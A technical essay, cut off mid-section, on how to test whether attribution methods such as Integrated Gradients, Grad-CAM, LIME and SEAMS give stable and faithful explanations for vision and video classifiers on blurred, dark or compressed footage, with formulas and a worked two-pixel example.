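# Testing whether explanations of vision models hold up on degraded video

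## What explanation methods are and why degraded video tests them

An explanation method takes a trained model and one input and returns an account of what led to the model's output. Engineers use these methods on vision models, which label photographs and video, because each label results from millions of additions and multiplications that nobody can read directly. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on still pictures, often with a little random noise added. Cameras in cars, shops and hospital wards produce blurred, dark and heavily compressed video, and a method that works on a clean photograph may not work on such video.

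The simplest vision model to explain is an image classifier. It takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class it can recognise; the class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. A video classifier does the same with a clip of T frames, each H by W pixels. T is usually small. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022) tested six action-recognition models in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*; three take 8 frames at a time, two take 16 and one takes 32. Sixteen frames at 224 by 224 contain about 2.4 million numbers. A model trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of ten-second clips of human actions, turns its input into 400 class scores.

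Suppose a camera over a kitchen counter feeds such a classifier, and "pouring water" gets the top score for one clip. An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel, region or frame a number for its importance to that output. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, write the map for class $j$ as $A^j = (A^j_1, \dots, A^j_D)$, where $D$ is the number of input values and $A^j_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the output for that class. Each map belongs to one class, so the same clip can have quite different maps for "pouring water" and "washing a glass". Software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. For the kitchen clip, the heatmap might show a warm patch over the stream of water and the rim of the glass, brightest in the frames where the glass fills.

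In *Saliency Tubes* (2019), the heat map for a 16-frame clip follows the moving parts of the scene rather than settling on the person. In *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation* (2019), the map for a clip of someone cutting a carrot ends up on the spot where the knife meets the carrot. In another kitchen clip, the highlighted regions include the hands, the sink and the water. These illustrations come from only a few clips, so they show what the output looks like but not how often it is right.

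*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, distinguishes five types of explanation. Besides attribution maps, a tester of video models will mostly meet concept explanations and written explanations. A concept explanation lists properties that a person can name, such as "flowing liquid" or "tilted container", which the method extracts from the model's intermediate layers. A written explanation is a sentence or two, such as "the person tilts the jug and the glass fills", which the model produces along with its label or a language model produces afterwards. The review sorts existing evaluation metrics into 41 groups. Of these, 25 apply to attribution maps, 6 have direct support in the literature for concept explanations, and 2 have it for written explanations. Anyone who wants to test written explanations on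 degraded video therefore has far fewer existing metrics to use.

### Why footage is harder than photographs

A corruption is a degradation that the tester applies to footage to imitate what happens to real recordings. Its severity is its strength on a fixed scale, commonly 1 to 5, with 0 for the clean input. Schiappa and colleagues built 18 corruptions at five severities each, and most have an obvious real-world cause. An unsteady camera smears the picture. Low light makes footage grainy, which testers imitate with random noise. Compression discards detail, sometimes a lot of it, to save bandwidth. Early in the pandemic, according to Schiappa and colleagues, Netflix and YouTube had to reduce their streaming quality. Buffering freezes or skips frames, and a hand-held camera tilts and shakes as it records. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021)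 similarly uses 12 corruption types at five severities to imitate the damage that models encounter in use. Both benchmarks test how corruptions affect the classifiers, but not how they affect the explanations.

Explanation methods are likely to have trouble with degraded video because the classifier may rely on different details when the picture is poor. Blur and compression tend to remove details like a stream of water, which is thin, transparent and moving. A classifier that recognizes "pouring water" by the stream in a clean clip may rely on the tilted jug in the degraded version.

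A dropped frame can also remove the decisive moment, though how much this matters depends on the footage. The models that Schiappa and colleagues tested lost little accuracy to frozen, skipped or shuffled frames on three datasets, including Kinetics-400. They lost more on SSv2, a collection of clips in which people perform basic actions with everyday objects. Pouring water is more like the actions in SSv2.

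Image classifiers can be inconsistent even on video that hasn't been degraded. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran classifiers on successive frames of ordinary video and found that ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave different predictions for neighbouring frames that look identical to the eye. Footage at 15 frames a second gives a model 15 chances a second to be inconsistent, compared with one for a photograph. Each time the predicted class changes, a map for the predicted class starts explaining a different class.

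Masking and adversarial changes resemble corruption but are distinct from it. Masking is a step within many explanation methods, which hide or replace parts of the input to measure how the class score responds. They do this on both clean and corrupted footage. Adversarial changes are alterations that someone computes to mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects results in which a nearly invisible adversarial change barely affects the prediction but drastically changes the map.

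### Prediction robustness, stability and faithfulness

When the kitchen footage gets worse, we can ask whether the label stays the same, whether the explanation stays the same, and whether the explanation is right. People confuse these three questions, and inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that one paper may use "robustness" for a property that another calls "stability" or even "fidelity".

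Prediction robustness is a property of the model alone. It means that the model predicts the same class for the clean and the corrupted input. Stability, which Dembinsky and colleagues call "continuity", is how little the explanation changes between those two inputs. Faithfulness, which they call "fidelity", is how well the explanation reflects what the model used. In an invented set of results for the kitchen camera, each of the three fails without the others.

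| Corruption | Predicted class | What the model used | What the map highlights | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | "pouring water" when clean, "washing a glass" when dark | the stream in both clips | the stream in both clips | prediction robustness |
| Noise | "pouring water" in both clips | the stream when clean, the tilted jug when noisy | the stream when clean, the tilted jug when noisy | stability |
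| Compression | "pouring water" in both clips | the stream in both clips | the edge of the counter in both clips | faithfulness |

A case similar to the darkness row also occurs on uncorrupted video. *Class Feature Pyramids* includes a clip whose correct label is "insert" but which the network labeled "put". The highlighted regions for the two classes almost overlap. The paper attributes this to the network separating the classes by features too weak to pass the threshold for drawing. A map that stays steady when video is degraded is therefore no evidence that the label has stayed the same.

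The compression row has a well-known precedent. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, recall a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods work as edge detectors whatever the model has learned. One of them is Guided Backpropagation, which traces a class score back through the network to the pixels. A picture of edges stays the same as long as the edges do, so it can get an excellent stability score while showing almost nothing about the classifier. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, likewise warn that a method that is perfectly stable on their own benchmark may point at irrelevant features every time.

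An explanation is faithful if it correctly shows what the model relied on, even if the model relied on the wrong thing. If a classifier predicts "pouring water" mainly from a tap in the background, a faithful map highlights the tap, although that looks wrong to a viewer. Inspecting the map by eye is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with two heatmaps for a picture of a bird. A sensible-looking map may come from a sound model and a faithful explanation, or from a flawed model and an unfaithful explanation that happens to look good. An odd-looking map may come from a flawed model that the explanation has exposed, or from a sound model and an unfaithful explanation. Degraded video makes these cases harder to tell apart, because the corruption can cause errors in both the model and the explanation method.

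The properties can fail separately, but they are not fully independent. If the model used the same things in both clips and the map still changed, at least one of the two maps is wrong. Stability tests are useful largely because of this inference, but its weak point is the assumption that the model used the same things in both clips.

### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

In a short workshop paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that explanations should be stable, meaning that similar inputs should have similar explanations. An explanation that is supposed to hold around a given input should stay roughly constant near it. It also can't be used to predict what the model will do with nearby inputs if it changes from one to the next. Popular methods did poorly by this standard. When the researchers added random noise to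 a handwritten digit, the classifier's probability for its predicted class barely moved, but the explanation maps changed considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion, two methods that work by masking. For a photograph of a dog, they searched for the nearby image that would change the map most. They found one that looks almost the same and has the same predicted class (bull mastiff) at nearly the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308), but a remarkably different map. The digit test is more relevant to degraded video because its noise was not chosen to disturb the maps, though it used only one digit and three noisy copies.

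The standing objection is that an explanation should change when the model's reasoning changes. *ExSum* (2022) states that robustness, meaning similar explanations for similar inputs, generally conflicts with correctness. Its example is a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test checks whether the second feature is above or below 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, follow different branches from the start, and the tree probably uses quite different features for each. Correct explanations of the two therefore have to differ, however alike the inputs look. The noise row of the table shows the same situation in a kitchen. *ExSum* still gives stability a role because erratic behaviour is harder for people to understand, but this is a matter of convenience for the reader and has no bearing on whether the explanation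 is true.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognised this difficulty themselves. They imagined a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the noise matters for some inputs and not for others. They thought that whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels depends on its purpose. Someone debugging the model wants an exact trace from output to input, including artefacts. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the thing it models needs the parts that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be steadier than the model. An engineer asking why the kitchen camera fails at night is debugging, and may need an unstable map.

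In a more recent version of the objection, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability tests usually count two images as similar because they look similar or are numerically close, and largely ignore the difference in the model's outputs. A weakness of the network then counts against the explanation method. When they added faint uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of ±0.06, it misclassified 85%. A map that changes along with the label in such cases is working correctly. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found the same problem on a larger scale. Cases where the predicted class changed can make up as much as 99% of the comparisons unless the tester excludes them.

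None of this shows that the explanation methods are reliable. Subhash and colleagues grant that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing model may have to change fast too, but they point out that an explanation can also change faster than the model does. Maps built from raw gradients, the local slopes of the class score, are noisy in this way. So when a map changes under corruption, the change may reflect the model or noise from the explanation method, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more hopefully that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. That seems a reasonable way to weed out arbitrary explanations, but the edge detectors are a counterexample to it as a general rule.

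Elangovan and Ting found that the explanation method can change which model appears to have the more stable explanations. They kept the images fixed and compared three networks' maps before and after further training, using 2,430 chest X-rays that all three classified correctly both times. With a method called LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the steadiest maps, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, a closely related method, the order reversed, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. The experiment didn't include blur or noise, so these figures don't cover degraded footage. But if the choice between two related methods can reverse a ranking on clean X-rays, a tester who runs a single method on dark or compressed video should report the result as specific to that method and model, not as a property of the model alone.

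## Stating what each method is meant to produce

Two explanation methods can disagree about the same network because they compute different things from it. Judging whether an explanation failed on dark or blurred footage therefore requires knowing the method's target quantity, which is what the method is defined to compute. The method failed if its explanation map changed while the target quantity stayed the same, but the map should change when the target quantity does.

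### Methods that use slopes or divide up the score

The simplest method is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the score $S_c$ for class $c$ near an image $I_0$ by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is a local slope, the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes by a tiny amount. For a colour picture, the method keeps the largest absolute slope among a pixel's three colour values, so the map shows how strongly a pixel affects the score but not in which direction.

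Integrated Gradients needs a reference input $x'$, such as a black picture. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the reference to the actual input $x$ and add up the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(x_t)\,dt, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope of the score with respect to pixel $i$. The method is meant to produce each pixel's share of the change in score between the reference and the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the shares add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

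The choice of reference matters a lot, and papers disagree about which to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for object recognition because a black picture scores close to zero for every object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey that sorts attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions, considers black almost always wrong for images and prefers a blurred or average picture. A black reference is a problem for night footage because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula is zero for every black pixel. A black kettle therefore gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on its blackness to recognize it.

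Shapley-based methods come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels or regions. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible and reference content fills the rest. With $d$ regions in the full set $N$, region $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

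This is the average change in score when region $i$ appears, taken over every order in which the regions could appear one by one. Calculating it exactly for $d$ regions takes $2^d$ masked inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this generally infeasible above 20 regions, so most software estimates the average by sampling.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide up the same total, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a black reference and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, since only $x_1$ limits the result, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but they also argued that a short list of desirable properties singles out Integrated Gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients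 Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four sets of properties that do single out the method within a class of methods. A tester can rely on those properties, but they don't make one division of the credit the true one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, without changing the total. The basic rule is

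$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has received and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. The target quantity is a share of the score under the chosen rule, and other rules give other shares. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP can also give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more lenient and says this problem doesn't arise for the standard rules on certain architectures. Either way, a tester should keep both the rule and the network fixed.

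### Methods that use a late layer or hide parts of the picture

Grad-CAM works inside the network. A convolutional network, which scans a picture with small learned filters, produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps in its last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map $A^k$ by the average slope of the class score $y^c$ with respect to it, add the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero:

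$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The method is meant to produce the positive evidence for the class in each cell of that layer. In VGG, a common network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A thin stream of water may be much narrower than one cell.

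Occlusion, LIME and RISE hide parts of the picture and measure how the model's score changes, without using its internals. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for convolutional networks, hides one patch at a time. Abhishek and Kamath describe the fill as a solid grey square. If $P_p(x)$ is the picture with patch $p$ hidden, the map gives that patch the value $f(x) - f(P_p(x))$, which is the drop in score from hiding that patch alone.

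RISE hides random parts of the picture in $N$ copies. With $z_i^{(n)} = 1$ when pixel $i$ is visible in copy $n$, and $p$ for the chance that a pixel is visible, the map is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(P_{z^{(n)}}(x)\big)\,z_i^{(n)}$$

With enough copies, this is the model's average score when pixel $i$ is visible. LIME also scores many masked copies, but it hides whole regions and then fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the scores:

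$$g^* = \arg\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(P_z(x)) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. LIME is meant to produce the coefficients of that local fit, one per region.

### Masks that keep only enough

A sufficiency mask marks a small part of the picture that is enough, on its own, to keep the model's output as it was. SEAMS, by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, searches for one by trial and adjustment, by default over 2,000 steps. It keeps the pixels under the mask and fills the rest with a mixture of two altered copies of the same picture, one strongly distorted and one heavily blurred. It then adjusts the mask to minimise

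$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\,\big\lVert g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of "pouring water", $\tilde{x}$ is the composite picture, and $\alpha$ limits how much of the original may stay visible. $\mathcal{A}$ stands for moderate random changes, including small shifts, blur and altered colours. The search therefore already favours masks that preserve the output under mild degradation.

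Trędowicz and colleagues warn that these masks are not importance maps in the usual sense. A pixel outside the mask may affect the model's output as much as one inside it if the picture contains the same information twice. The masks also vary from run to run. Over five random starts on the same network, masks for the class probability overlapped by about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is identical, while masks from two different networks overlapped by only 0.13. A tester who compares a clean mask with a corrupted one should first know how much two clean masks differ.

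When only the top 10% of pixels remained, SEAMS kept the average class probability at 74.2% on one network, compared with 51.0% for Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that SEAMS finds sufficient regions. It doesn't show that the shares Integrated Gradients assigns to pixels are wrong, because the test measures sufficiency and those shares are meant to measure something else.

### A model with two pixels

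A very small example shows how far correct methods can differ. Suppose a frame of the kitchen footage has only two pixels, one on the stream of water and one on the tilted jug, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 (black) and 1. The score for "pouring water" is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

In this two-pixel example, either pixel at full brightness is enough for the top score, and the other then adds nothing. This flattening is called saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a small network with this behaviour in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show what gradients and masking can miss. The clean frame, (1, 1), scores 1, and darkening it to (0.4, 0.4) lowers the score only to 0.8. Black is both the reference and the fill for hidden pixels.

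| Method | Clean frame (1, 1) | Dark frame (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| RISE, each pixel visible half the time | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| LIME, without the complexity penalty | between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) |
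| Smallest sufficient set | either pixel alone | both pixels |

On the clean frame, the gradient is zero because a tiny change to either pixel leaves the sum well above 1. On the dark frame, the sum is 0.8, so a small increase in either pixel raises the score by the same amount, and the gradient is 1 for both pixels. A stability score would heavily penalize this change from a blank map to a fully lit one, even though both maps show the correct gradient.

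Occlusion also starts at zero, because hiding one bright pixel leaves the other, which is enough to keep the output unchanged. For Integrated Gradients, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from black and 0 over the second half, giving each pixel 0.5. On the dark frame, the slope is 1 along the whole path, but the path is shorter. For the Shapley value, the first pixel to appear on the clean frame adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each pixel comes first half the time, so each gets 0.5.

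The LRP row is for a network with one hidden unit $h = \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and the output $1 - h$, with the constants counted as extra inputs. On the clean frame, $h$ is zero and the constant in the output takes all the relevance. The results equal gradient times input, which is consistent with Shrikumar and colleagues' claim that the original LRP rules are equivalent to it apart from scaling.

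The RISE scores in the table are informative only when compared between pixels. A third pixel that the model ignores would get 0.75 on the clean frame and 0.4 on the dark one, so the difference between it and the other two shrinks from 0.25 to 0.2. LIME's weights on the clean frame depend on how strongly the user discounts heavily masked versions. If all four masked versions count equally, each pixel gets a weight of 0.5. If the fully black version counts for almost nothing, both weights fall to nearly zero, because the other three versions all score 1. Darkening can therefore raise or lower LIME's weights, depending on this setting.

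The last row has a counterpart in real images. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used a picture with two patches, either of which was enough for the same prediction. Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the most influential region of a fixed size, marked only one patch. Most other methods marked both, but not always because the patches affected the prediction. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, also marked features that had no effect on it.

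A gradient can also shrink to nearly zero where the model's score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from black up to normal and ran each version through GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The score levelled off for every photograph, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. For a photograph of a reflex camera, the gradients were large in the dark versions, and the strongest were on the camera. At full brightness they were nearly zero, and the map mostly highlighted areas to the left of and above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. Here the maps from the dark versions were the better guide to what the model used, but a stability test would have penalised them for differing from the map of the clean photograph.

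### What brightness, shifts and lost detail should do

For Integrated Gradients with a black reference, the effect of uniform darkening follows from the formula. Multiplying every pixel by $\lambda$ moves the frame back along the path from black that the clean frame already used. A change of variable gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\lambda x) = x_i \int_0^{\lambda} \frac{\partial f(\beta x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta$$

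The dark map is the clean map without the last part of the sum. The entries in that part must add up to $f(x) - f(\lambda x)$. If the score barely changed, they add up to nearly zero, though individual pixels can still gain or lose a lot. Darkening could even improve the map, because it removes the saturated end of the path first. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) compared the saturated and unsaturated parts of the path on 2,500 photographs. The saturated part looked noisier, and the full map resembled the saturated part more closely than the unsaturated part. Real night footage also contains sensor noise, which this calculation leaves out.

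When a method hides part of a dark frame, the fill colour affects the result. Covering a dark region with black removes less than covering a bright one. A grey square may be the brightest object in a very dark frame, and the score may then respond to the square rather than to the loss of what it covers.

Shifts are a simpler case. Suppose $T$ moves the picture a few pixels sideways. If the shift never changes the score, then $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every picture, and differentiating both sides gives $\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$, so the gradient map must move with the picture. The same holds for Integrated Gradients and pixel-level Shapley values when the reference is one uniform colour. Maps from methods that use a grid or regions follow the shift less exactly. A Grad-CAM cell on VGG is 16 pixels wide, so a 5-pixel shift may blur the map or not move it, whereas a 16-pixel shift should move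 it by one cell. Real networks' scores are only roughly unchanged by shifts, and content leaves the frame at the edges, so a tester should check whether the score changed before concluding that the map is wrong.

Loss of detail is the hardest case to predict. The definitions of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values fix only the new total, not how it should be distributed. The result also depends heavily on the reference. If the tester blurs the footage about as much as a blurred reference, $x$ and $x'$ are nearly the same picture, so Integrated Gradients correctly returns values near zero everywhere. A SEAMS mask may shrink for a similar reason, since part of the fill is a blurred copy that now looks like the footage itself. Grad-CAM may hardly change because its map had no fine detail, so a steady map is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the detail.

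| Method | Target quantity | Expected response to corruption | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Local slope of the score | Can appear, vanish or spread in the dark or under blur; follows a shift | A tiny change to a pixel alters the score at a different rate from the slope |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change in score from the reference | Total follows the score; small values where footage resembles the reference | Shares don't add up to the change in score, or keep changing as steps are added |
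| Shapley value | Average effect of revealing a region | Total follows the score; credit spreads or concentrates as regions duplicate or need each other | A region with no effect in any combination gets credit, or samples disagree widely |
| LRP | Share of the score under a stated rule | Total follows the score; pixel shares can jump when saturation ends | Relevance, with constants included, doesn't add up to the score |
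| Grad-CAM | Positive class evidence per cell of a late layer | Little response to shifts smaller than a cell; may respond little to fine blur | Map stays put after a shift of several cells while the score holds |
| Occlusion | Fall in score when one patch disappears | Can rise when a duplicate cue is lost; shrinks as the patch comes to resemble the fill | The fill acts as a new object, so the result no longer measures removal |
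| LIME | Weights of a local linear fit | Depends on regions, fill and weighting; software may redraw regions on a blurred frame | The fit predicts masked copies badly, or its weights change with the random draw |
| RISE | Average score when a pixel is visible | Overall level follows the average score of masked copies; the contrast within the map matters | Two sets of random masks differ as much as clean and corrupted maps |
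| SEAMS | Compact region that preserves an output | Can grow when duplicate cues are lost, or switch between equally good regions | The output changes when only the chosen region remains with the stated fill |

### Would one common standard be better?

A weakness of judging each method by its own definition is that some methods can hardly fail. A gradient map is correct unless the software has a bug, even if the map is useless to the person looking at it. Someone reviewing an alarm from a shop camera wants to know what in the picture set it off, not how the model's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. On this view, every method should face the same test, usually whether its map locates the object.

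Researchers have expected these maps to locate objects since the methods were introduced. Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large slopes to correspond to the object's location, and used their maps to find objects. Selvaraju and colleagues defined a good visual explanation as one that locates the object and captures fine detail. They drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and compared it with a box that people had drawn. On VGG-16, the error rate was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps. This kind of test is attractive for degraded footage because the jug is in the same place after compression, so one set of boxes works for every severity. The result is also easy to understand.

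The main drawback of a location score is that it can penalize a faithful map for highlighting something other than the object, such as the tap in the background in the earlier case. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf, and a location score would count this as an error even if the leaf contributed to the prediction. In the two-pixel example, a box around the stream of water would count half of the Integrated Gradients map as an error, although the map was right to assign that half to the jug. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a perfect location score can also hide a model's switch to background cues. In poor footage, this switch is what a tester most wants to detect.

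Location scores also depend on an arbitrary cutoff, which the tester must choose because a heatmap has no edge. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods with expert outlines of skin lesions in 500 images. With the cutoff at 0.3 of the scale, XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions, came first with an overlap of 0.278, and LIME came fourth with 0.157. With the cutoff at 0.7, LIME came first, still at 0.157, and XRAI fell to 0.148. Combining nineteen cutoffs, as Aksoy recommends, removes that choice but not the effect of object size. Grad-CAM's combined score was 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones. In video, a person walking towards the camera could likewise raise the score by appearing larger.

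Some readers need to know whether the map highlights the object, so this is worth reporting as a separate result. It shouldn't be the test of whether the explanation is correct. A user who only wants to find the object would do better with an object detector.

### What to write down before degrading anything

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a practical way to specify a method's target quantity. It covers methods that assign each feature a number, most of which aim for numbers that add up to a prediction or a change in one. It traces the differences between these methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the reference is, which path leads from the reference to the input, how the method samples masked copies, and what total it passes back through the network. Its example is $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives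 each input 0.5. With the reference (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both answers are correct for the same model and prediction. The survey concludes that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share these choices.

The survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist based on these choices. The first three items specify the question: the model and the exact output to explain, the features and how the map displays them, and the reference. The next four specify the method: what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling scheme, which mathematical properties hold, and the number of steps or samples, with random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a check that the map depends on what the model learned, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply. The field hasn't adopted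 the checklist as a standard.

Several items matter more on degraded footage than on clean photographs. One is the choice between a raw class score and a probability. A probability can rise because the scores of other classes fell, so darkness could raise the probability of "pouring water" just by lowering the score for "washing a glass". Another is how the maps are displayed. Software often rescales each map so that its largest value is 1. In the two-pixel example, this makes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4) identical and hides the fall in the score.

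A corruption test also needs an entry, missing from the checklist, for whether the reference stays fixed or the software recomputes it from each corrupted frame. Recomputing a blurred reference changes the comparison at every severity. For the kitchen camera, a usable entry might specify Integrated Gradients on the raw score for "pouring water", with a fixed black reference, a straight path in 200 steps, signed values, and no rescaling between frames. A SEAMS mask needs a different entry that lists the preserved output, the two fills, the penalty on the budget, the random changes applied during the search, and the seeds.

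## Explaining models that watch video

A video classifier can recognise an action from how things look, how they move, or the order of events. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, imagine a kitchen robot whose classifier correctly labels a clip "put-down plate". If the classifier relied on the plate's appearance and inferred the action from context, it will probably fail when a hand covers the plate. If it relied on the downward movement, it will probably fail when someone lowers a bowl. An ordinary heatmap could highlight the plate and the hand in both cases, so Vasu and colleagues compute separate masks for appearance and motion.

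A gradient map that keeps only absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues' does, can be the same for a score that depends on appearance and one that depends on change over time. Suppose one spot in the kitchen clip has brightness $x_1$ in one frame and $x_2$ in the next. A score that depends on appearance might be $x_1 + x_2$, and a score that depends on brightening might be $x_2 - x_1$. Their slopes are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the map is (1, 1) for both. It is also (1, 1) for $x_1 - x_2$, which detects dimming.

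Two actions can differ only in the order of their frames. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as pulling something from left to right and pulling it from right to left. Playing one clip backwards reverses the direction of movement but keeps the same frames.

### Heatmaps frame by frame and from a late layer

The simplest approach treats each frame as a photograph. If an image classifier $g$ scores the frames separately and the software averages the scores, then

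$$f(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\partial g(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

When a classifier processes each frame separately and ignores their order, each frame's saliency map correctly depends only on that frame, and shuffling the clip would only shuffle the maps. In a network whose filters span several frames, the gradient for one frame also depends on the others, so a frame's map no longer reflects that frame alone.

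*Saliency Tubes* compares the two kinds of network on a clip of someone stirring, with most of the stirring in the middle. The network that processed frames separately had highlighted regions in every frame, while the 3D network, whose filters span time, had them only in frames with movement. The comparison uses only one clip, and the networks were trained differently, so it illustrates the difference without measuring it.

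The *Saliency Tubes* method uses the last 3D convolutional layer. For class $c$, it adds up the layer's feature maps $a_j$, each multiplied by the weight $w_{cj}$ that connects it to the class:

$$\mathrm{tube}_c(t,h,w) = \sum_{j:\,w_{cj} \ge \tau} w_{cj}\,a_j(t,h,w)$$

The threshold $\tau$ drops features with little weight, and the software then stretches the result to the size of the clip. Grad-CAM works similarly but uses average gradients as its weights. In a clip of someone opening a door, the tube stayed bright where the door had been, even after the door left the picture. A bright patch may therefore reflect evidence from earlier frames.

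These maps are coarse in time as well as space. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, point out that when a 3D network merges neighbouring time steps, neighbouring frames get the same map. In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), the same researchers ran Grad-CAM on R(2+1)D, a common 3D network, and got maps with an eighth as many time steps as the clip. A 16-frame clip therefore gets two maps, which the software stretches over all 16 frames. The resulting heatmap looks smooth but can't show which single frame mattered.

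### Masks optimised over space and time

The 2021 paper's own method, Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbations (STEP), searches for a small part of the clip that keeps the class probability high while blur covers the rest. The mask $M$ gives every pixel in every frame a value between 0 and 1. In frame $t$, the masked clip is

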